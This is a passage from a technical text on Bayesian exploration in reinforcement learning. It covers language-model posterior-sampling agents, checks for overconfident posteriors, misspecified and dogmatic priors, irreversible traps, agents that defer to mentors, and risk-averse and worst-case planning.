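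This does not show that the language model's draws were better than exact ones. In the two-option problem, the greedy agent was ahead of posterior sampling for the first eight choices, so an agent that explores too little can look good in a short run. Arumugam and Griffiths ran the language-model agent only 20 times and caution against claims of superiority. The temperature also needs tuning, like β in the bonus methods, whereas exact posterior sampling has no such setting.

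### Where the language-model agent failed

RiverSwim was harder. Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the river to three states, with six steps per episode. Swimming upstream succeeds 35% of the time, and the reward is 1 at the far end and 0.005 at the starting end. With GPT-4o, regret grew almost linearly. Sometimes the acting model misread the probabilities in the hypothesis, and sometimes the updating model dropped a transition from the text. Giving the agent all the deterministic transitions in advance helped in many runs, but too many others still failed.

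With o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, the regret levelled off at about the same rate as for ordinary PSRL. The change of model may not explain all of the improvement, because the temperature for drawing hypotheses also differed. The o1-mini runs used 1, while the GPT-4o runs that Arumugam and Griffiths describe as failures used 0.5, which is within the range where the bandit agent was nearly greedy.

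With one more state in the river and 20 steps per episode, regret again grew linearly. The sampled hypotheses still assigned some probability to impossible transitions long after the data should have ruled them out. Even when a hypothesis was close to the truth, the acting model often chose the small nearby reward over the long swim. Both sampling a hypothesis and acting on it had failed, although an ordinary program can perform these steps exactly in this environment.

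### Codes, words and customers

The approach is more useful where a table is out of the question. In the combination-lock task, the agent has eight attempts to find a code of three different digits. There are 720 codes, and after each digit the agent learns whether it is in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. In Wordle, it has six attempts. Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three others built from language models:

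- In Reflexion, a model writes advice for itself after each episode.
- In-context reinforcement learning shows the model a random selection of its past episodes.
- In-context policy iteration uses a model to predict the results of each action and then takes the best one.

The posterior-sampling agent had the lowest regret in both games when all the agents used GPT-4o. Reflexion's early advice was to try untested digits, without a plan for doing so. In-context policy iteration never received a reward, so it chose at random. In Wordle, all the agents improved with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but the best rival using it was still not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

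Arumugam and Griffiths ran most agents 20 times on the lock and 40 times on Wordle. They adjusted the prompts by hand, and those for the posterior-sampling roles needed more adjustment than those for the competing methods, which may have favoured their method. On the lock, their method also used more text than its two strongest competitors because GPT-4o tended to list every remaining code, but its regret was lower even for the same amount of text.

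Like all posterior sampling, the agent handles actions whose only benefit is information poorly. Once it knows three letters of a five-letter word, it guesses only words that contain them, so it can test only two new letters at a time. Arumugam and Griffiths therefore tried information-directed sampling, using language models to estimate the expected regret and information gain of each action. In a bandit problem with ten ordinary options and one that reveals the answer, this agent chose the revealing option immediately. It also solved the combination lock faster.

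The most realistic task was customer service, in which the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem by asking questions or suggesting fixes. One language model played the customer and another judged whether the problem was solved. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, but the list sometimes omitted the true cause. The posterior-sampling agent often succeeded, but its results were not clearly different from those of the competing agents.

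Arumugam and Griffiths then gave GPT-4o the true solution as one possibility and let it choose how probable that solution was. With that prior, the agent did far better than its rivals, which shows that the sampling and acting steps worked when the possibilities included the true solution. A company with a new customer could not guarantee that, so the version with the generated prior is the better guide to practical performance.

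These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable. Arumugam and Griffiths expected the planning failures to fade as models improved, so the four-state river is weak evidence about what such an agent could do now. Current models can also write and run programs. For a river with four states, the counting and the backward calculation take only a few lines of code, and the language models are needed only for problems described in words. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) cites the agent as an example of a more general approach, in which an established algorithm determines what each language model does and in what order.

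### Recognising a poor approximate posterior

An agent with a poor approximate posterior can still have accurate average estimates and collect a fair amount of reward, so the fault is easy to miss. The best way to detect it is to test the approximate method on a problem small enough to have an exact answer. After one failed service, the operator's belief about $p$ is Beta(1, 2), so on average one draw in nine should exceed 2/3. If the method gives 100 draws and none exceeds 2/3, its spread is almost certainly too small, because 100 exact draws would produce that result less than once in 100,000 tries.

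In larger problems there is no exact posterior to compare with, but the draws should still disagree where there are no data. Vashishtha trained several kinds of model on points arranged in a ring and measured how much ten draws disagreed in the empty centre and on the ring.

| Method | Disagreement in the empty centre | Disagreement on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-process prior | 1.41 | 0.18 |
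| Ensemble with fixed random networks | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Dropout (random parts of one network switched off) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Variational approximation | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The variational method clearly failed, because it was as sure about the centre as about the ring. The ranking of the other methods is less informative, because the size of the disagreement depends on the prior, and Vashishtha chose a wide one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues add a test of whether the spread is useful. They run a fixed policy, compare its estimated values with the rewards it collects, and check whether the spread is larger where the errors are larger.

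If posterior samples have too little spread, the agent acts greedily. For bandit problems, Arumugam and Griffiths use two measures from earlier work on language models. The suffix failure rate at time $t$ is the share of runs in which the agent never takes the best option from $t$ until the end. If it is high early on, many runs have settled on the wrong option. The other measure is how often the agent has taken its least-used option. This stays high for an agent that chooses at random, but should fall as evidence builds up for an agent that learns. An agent needs to do well on both, because random choice gives a low suffix failure rate without any learning.

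The most visible sign is regret that keeps growing linearly. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the second half of a run adds about 41% as much as the first half. If the two halves add the same amount, the agent has stopped improving. A short run can hide this. At a temperature of 1, the five-option agent's errors did little harm over 100 choices, but Arumugam and Griffiths expected linear regret in a longer run. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the best possible reward, so the designer has to check whether the average reward is still rising.

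Linearly growing regret can also come from the planner. To find out whether the posterior or the planner is at fault, the designer can replace one of them with an exact version in a small problem. If the agent still fails when it plans with the true model, the posterior is at most part of the cause. The acting model in RiverSwim failed in this way, choosing badly even with accurate hypotheses.

The remaining check compares forecasts with data the agent has not yet seen, as in the test of a prior against real records. The forecast is the range of results that many sampled models predict for the agent's actions, and the data should come from the next episode. A random sample held back from past episodes closely resembles the training data, so a model can predict it well and still be badly overconfident about the places the agent is about to explore.

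## Wrong priors and mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can detect a wrong belief by comparing its forecasts with new data, but only if it encounters situations where the belief is wrong. Detecting the error helps only if the agent can recover from what happens in those situations. Most of the methods so far take both conditions for granted, assuming that the prior gives the true model a reasonable weight and that no single action can ruin all later outcomes.

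### Settling on the nearest wrong model

Suppose the operator thinks that servicing works at a rate of either 0.35 or 0.7, but the true rate is 0.6. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 0.7, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If 60 of the first 100 services succeed, the odds are about 43,000 to 1, and the operator is practically certain of a false rate. In general, the belief settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here that is 0.7 if the true rate is above 0.527, and 0.35 if it is below.

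With two days left, the operator expects 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 from servicing a worn machine and 0.8 from running it, and therefore services it every time. Servicing is really worth 0.76, so the operator loses 0.04 each time, however long this goes on. Adding a third candidate at 0.6 would end the loss, and so would using a Beta prior. The language-model agent in the customer-service task had the same problem whenever its list of causes omitted the true one.

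This operator at least keeps collecting evidence, so anyone who compares the forecast 70% with the observed 60% can see that something is wrong.

### A prior that the agent never tests

A confident prior can also keep the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the new option in the two-option problem pays off with probability 0.9 or 0.3, and the known option pays off with probability 0.6 as before. The true value is 0.9, but the agent gives that value a probability of only 0.5%. The agent has 100 choices.

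Trying the new option once gives up 0.6 − 0.303 = 0.297 in expected reward. Even if a single try revealed the option's true rate, it would add an expected gain of only 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 on each of the 99 later choices, or 0.149 in all. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never tries the new option and loses 30 over the run. Its belief about the option never changes, and neither does the greedy agent's. A longer run may not help if the agent discounts future rewards. With γ = 0.95, an agent that assigns the higher rate a probability below 1/21 never tries the new option, however many choices it has.

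Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, contrast this with passive learning, where the prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate. An agent that has screened out an option gets no data about it. They also point out that screening is why good prior knowledge is so useful when there are many options and little time, as on a news site with thousands of articles.

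Posterior sampling does better here in the long run. On average, it draws the higher rate once in 200 choices and then tries the new option. Each success triples the odds that the higher rate is correct.

### Dogmatic priors

It might seem enough to give every possible environment some probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it is not. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all environments that a computer program can simulate, typically with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Leike and Hutter build a bad prior for it as follows:

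1. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as always taking the known option.
2. Define an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.
3. Give this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.05 the weights are 95.2% and 4.8%. If receiving the highest reward forever is worth 1, departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.048. The agent stays with the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.05. While it does, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the weights. Although every environment still has 1/21 of its ordinary probability, the agent never finds out which one it is in. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior.

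Such a prior can keep an agent on any option, or in any loop of states, that gives some reward. In a task where the agent must predict the next bit of a sequence, it can keep the agent on a policy that is right a third of the time, while random guessing is right half the time. It cannot trap an agent that plans only one step ahead, because what the prior predicts for later steps does not affect that agent's choice.

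Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent's lifetime is limited, then for every policy there is a prior under which that policy alone is optimal. Bayes-optimality therefore rules out no behaviour unless something also restricts the prior. Calling a Bayes-optimal policy rational means that it is consistent with the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs need a separate justification. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

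Testing the agent's forecasts would not expose the fault either, because AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly and stays wrong only about the actions it avoids.

Leike and Hutter regard the priors they construct as unnatural, although they report that an attempt to define a natural universal prior failed. They also note an exception to their result: the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best one if the agent can get from any state of an MDP to any other and looks further and further ahead as time goes on.

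### How the loss grows with the error

Most wrong priors are only slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of models. If the average rewards of the options lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

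$$2T^2\varepsilon$$

less over T choices than Thompson sampling with the right one. At each choice, the two agents' posteriors lead them to different options with a probability of at most 2ε on average. Over the whole run, their histories part with a probability of at most 2Tε, and after that the loss is at most T.

With ten choices and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 choices it is 200, which is more than the agent could lose. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about T²ε/2, so the loss does grow with T² in the worst case. These examples have far more options than choices, and an ε much smaller than 1/T. For an agent that draws n models before each choice, both the upper and lower bounds are n times larger.

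An agent that plans exactly is less sensitive to a wrong prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the prior by ε changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most εT. The best policy under the wrong prior therefore loses at most 2εT under the right one, or 0.2 in the example with ten choices.

Cai and colleagues measure the error by the KL divergence from the true prior to the agent's prior. With A options, the average regret per choice under Thompson sampling is at most

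$$\sqrt{\frac{A \ln A}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{A\,\mathrm{KL}}{2}}.$$

For ten options and a divergence of 0.01, the first term falls from 0.34 after 100 choices to 0.034 after 10,000, while the second stays at 0.22. Cai and colleagues give an example in which regret per choice stays constant, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

These worst-case results are consistent with the older theorems, which show that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than T whenever the prior covers every possibility. The older theorems keep the environment fixed as T grows, while the worst-case results use the hardest environment for each T. An agent that gives the true environment a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 may wait about 1,000 choices before acting on it. That delay is a tiny part of a run of a million choices but most of a run of 1,000.

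### Learners without a stated prior

Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that every learner has a prior, even if nobody has stated it. Leike and Hutter's theorem partly supports this, because any policy with a limited lifetime behaves like a Bayes-optimal policy for some prior. A designer who avoids choosing a prior has still built an agent that favours some environments over others. Stating the prior lets people criticise it, simulate from it and correct it. Belomestny and colleagues add that without prior knowledge an agent has to experiment exhaustively in every state.

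However, the theorem does not fully support the reply. The prior that makes a given policy optimal may be a dogmatic one that nobody would defend, and acting as if one held a belief is no reason to think it sensible. Some learners also depend much less on how a prior divides its weight. UCRL2's regret guarantee, for example, holds in every environment that has a finite number of states and lets the agent get from any state to any other. But these conditions are assumptions too, and the second one rules out irreversible mistakes.

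### States that the agent cannot leave

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to time. In the paper's example, the agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it enters a state where it earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles.

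If an agent that knows nothing else takes *a* first with probability $q$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $(1-q)T$ in the first environment and at least $qT$ in the second, so it is at least $T/2$ in one of them. No learning rule can improve on this, because the agent must act before it has any evidence, and any evidence it gets in the trap comes too late to help.

Resetting the environment after each episode removes the problem, because the agent then loses at most the rest of one episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Some theorems assume this implicitly by comparing the agent at each step with the best policy from its current state. An agent in a trap does perfectly by that measure, because every action there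 is equally bad.

### Weighing the danger and drawing from it

The Bayes-optimal agent and posterior sampling treat a possible trap differently. Suppose a machine earns 0.6 a day at normal speed, and nobody can replace it. A faster setting either earns 1 every day or wrecks the machine on first use. The operator has 100 days left and believes with probability $d$ that the faster setting wrecks the machine.

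Trying the faster setting is worth $100(1 - d)$ on average and leaving it alone is worth 60, so the Bayes-optimal operator tries it if $d$ is below 0.4. The number of days doesn't affect this choice, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow with it. An operator who uses posterior sampling draws a model each morning and tries the setting if the drawn model is the safe one. The table gives the expected totals.

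| Probability of danger | Knowing the truth | Bayes-optimal | Posterior sampling | Chance that sampling wrecks the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | 70 (tries it) | 70.0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 (never tries it) | 50.1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 62 | 60 (never tries it) | 15.4 | 94% |

In the last row, the operator is 95% sure that the setting is dangerous, and posterior sampling still wrecks the machine almost every time. Each draw has a 5% chance of being the safe model, and the belief does not change until the operator tries the setting, so over 100 mornings a try is nearly certain. Keeping each draw for 20 days would reduce the chance of a try to 23%. In an ordinary bandit problem, continuing to try unlikely options is the method's strength, because a bad try wastes only one choice.

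The Bayes-optimal plan can be unsafe. At $d$ = 0.3, it wrecks the machine in 30% of cases because taking that risk gives a higher reward on average. Its Bayesian regret, the gap between the second and third columns, doubles if the number of days doubles. The plan also depends on $d$, and experience cannot correct a wrong $d$ in time, because an operator who gives a dangerous setting only a 0.3 probability of being dangerous learns of the mistake by losing the machine.

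### An agent that must try everything

An agent can overcome a dogmatic prior by exploring more, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to do this. Leike and Hutter had already warned that such exploration requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to have extremely bad consequences. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

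An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a program can simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current position. This guarantee is weak, since an agent in a trap satisfies it. Even so, an agent must try everything infinitely often to meet it.

To see why, suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only five times, although it keeps getting the chance. Now imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that the sixth attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. A program can simulate this environment too. The agent would observe the same things in both, so it would never make the sixth attempt in the second environment and would always fall short of the best value there, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of attempts.

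Some sequences of actions may destroy the agent. If each attempt at one has a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance falls towards zero as attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning no longer able to bring about its own destruction. A slightly weaker version of this result covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, such as one that uses Thompson sampling.

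The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly the highest reward forever, and that the agent's prior rules out no computable environment. The argument therefore does not apply to an agent whose prior excludes secret rewards for the sixth attempt. The theorem also does not establish how soon the agent will be destroyed. It is an argument against making the guarantee a goal for agents in dangerous environments.

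AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. After a failure at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of at least 102/103 to the second action never giving a reward, so another try is not worth the lost reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given their theorem.

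### Wider priors and learned priors

The simplest remedy for a wrong prior is to spread it more widely. In the two-option example, giving the higher rate a probability of 20% instead of 0.5% would make the agent try the new option, but the agent would also spend more time on options that turn out to be poor. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes the same trade-off in how fast Thompson sampling's posterior narrows. A wider prior can be harmful when there may be a trap. For example, moving the operator's $d$ from 0.95 towards 0.3 makes the prior less confident and the machine more likely to break.

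Simchowitz and colleagues tested how well an agent can learn its prior from related tasks, using simulated tasks with six options and ten choices each. After exploring in 5,000 tasks, an agent that had learned both the average rewards and the correlations between them performed nearly as well as one that knew the true prior. An agent that had learned only the averages did much worse. Their theoretical guarantee can require a very large number of tasks. For success rates with Beta priors, that number is proportional to A²/ε², where A is the number of options and ε is the error. With six options and an error of 0.01, this is 360,000 before a constant factor.

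### Asking for help

A person who already knows the dangers can give the agent knowledge it cannot safely gain by itself. Kosoy's agent uses posterior sampling, with models that describe an advisor's behaviour as well as the environment. It drops models whose probability has become very small, and before each action it checks all the rest. If the advisor might take the planned action under every remaining model, the agent takes it. Otherwise it hands the decision to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

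The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best action with at least some minimum probability, but may otherwise perform badly. Under these conditions, when the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows by a factor of 16, the regret bound grows by a factor of 8 and the typical number of requests for help doubles. The method needs a finite list of models that contains the true one, so it handles traps but not a wrong prior.

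Plaut and colleagues don't use a prior. Their agent asks a mentor what to do when its current state is too far from every state where the mentor has recommended the action it is considering. As the run gets longer, the agent's average regret per step, measured against the mentor, and its rate of requests both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states, and that the agent can measure how similar two states are.

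The number of requests grows quickly with $n$, the number of coordinates that describe a state. Ignoring constants, it is $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. For a million steps, that is 100,000 requests with two coordinates and more than 500,000 with ten.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor take over with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The design is idealised because it needs a posterior over all computable environments. They prefer a mentor who takes control to one who only vetoes bad actions, because a mentor may never attempt a dangerous sequence of actions that is complicated and unfamiliar, but still fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

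### Planning for bad outcomes

Without a mentor, an agent can still give up some average reward for protection against bad outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) optimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total reward in a BAMDP instead of its average. CVaR is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. They show that the resulting policy avoids both the risk from not knowing the model and the risk from chance within it. They restate the problem as a two-player game and solve it approximately with tree search.

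For the faster setting with $d$ = 0.3, the worst half of outcomes combines a 30% chance of a total of 0 with a 20% chance of a total of 100, for an average of 40. Normal speed gives 60, so an operator who plans for the worst half stays at normal speed, although the Bayes-optimal operator tries the faster setting. But CVaR relies on the same prior. If a setting is dangerous but the operator gives that a probability of only 0.1%, even the worst 5% of outcomes average 98, and the operator tries it.

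Worst-case planning drops the probabilities over models. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) consider experts who disagree about a model when there is no reason to trust one more than another. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the experts' models. The experts must state rewards on the same scale, or one expert's model can arbitrarily dominate the result.

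This kind of planning never tries the faster setting if the dangerous model is on the list, however improbable that model is. If the dangerous model is not on the list, the method offers no protection. Minimising the worst-case regret leads to a quite different choice. Never trying the setting has a regret of 40 if the setting is safe, and trying it has a regret of 60 if it is dangerous. Trying it with probability 0.4 limits the expected regret to 24 in both cases, but carries a 40% chance of wrecking the machine if the danger is real. Worst-case regret is therefore the wrong criterion when losing the machine is unacceptable.

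Worst-case planning also involves a prior, because the agent in effect plans against the least favourable one, as with worst-case regret. Bovy and colleagues describe this prior as an opponent's choice in a game.

Planning for the worst case is no easier to compute than planning for an average. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that with a finite list of models, partial observations and a fixed number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a policy can guarantee a given reward in every model. Chadès and colleagues showed that planning for an average over a list of models is also PSPACE-complete. The worst case adds the complication that the best policy may have to choose at random. In Kosoy's pair of environments, neither first action guarantees any reward if the agent always starts with it. Choosing the first action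 by coin toss, then repeating it if it gave a reward, guarantees an expected reward of at least T/2 in both environments.

Brice and colleagues show that the agent never needs to mix more fixed plans than there are models. An algorithm can therefore build the plans one action at a time, storing only their expected rewards under each model, so it needs only polynomial memory. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if an approximate answer is enough.
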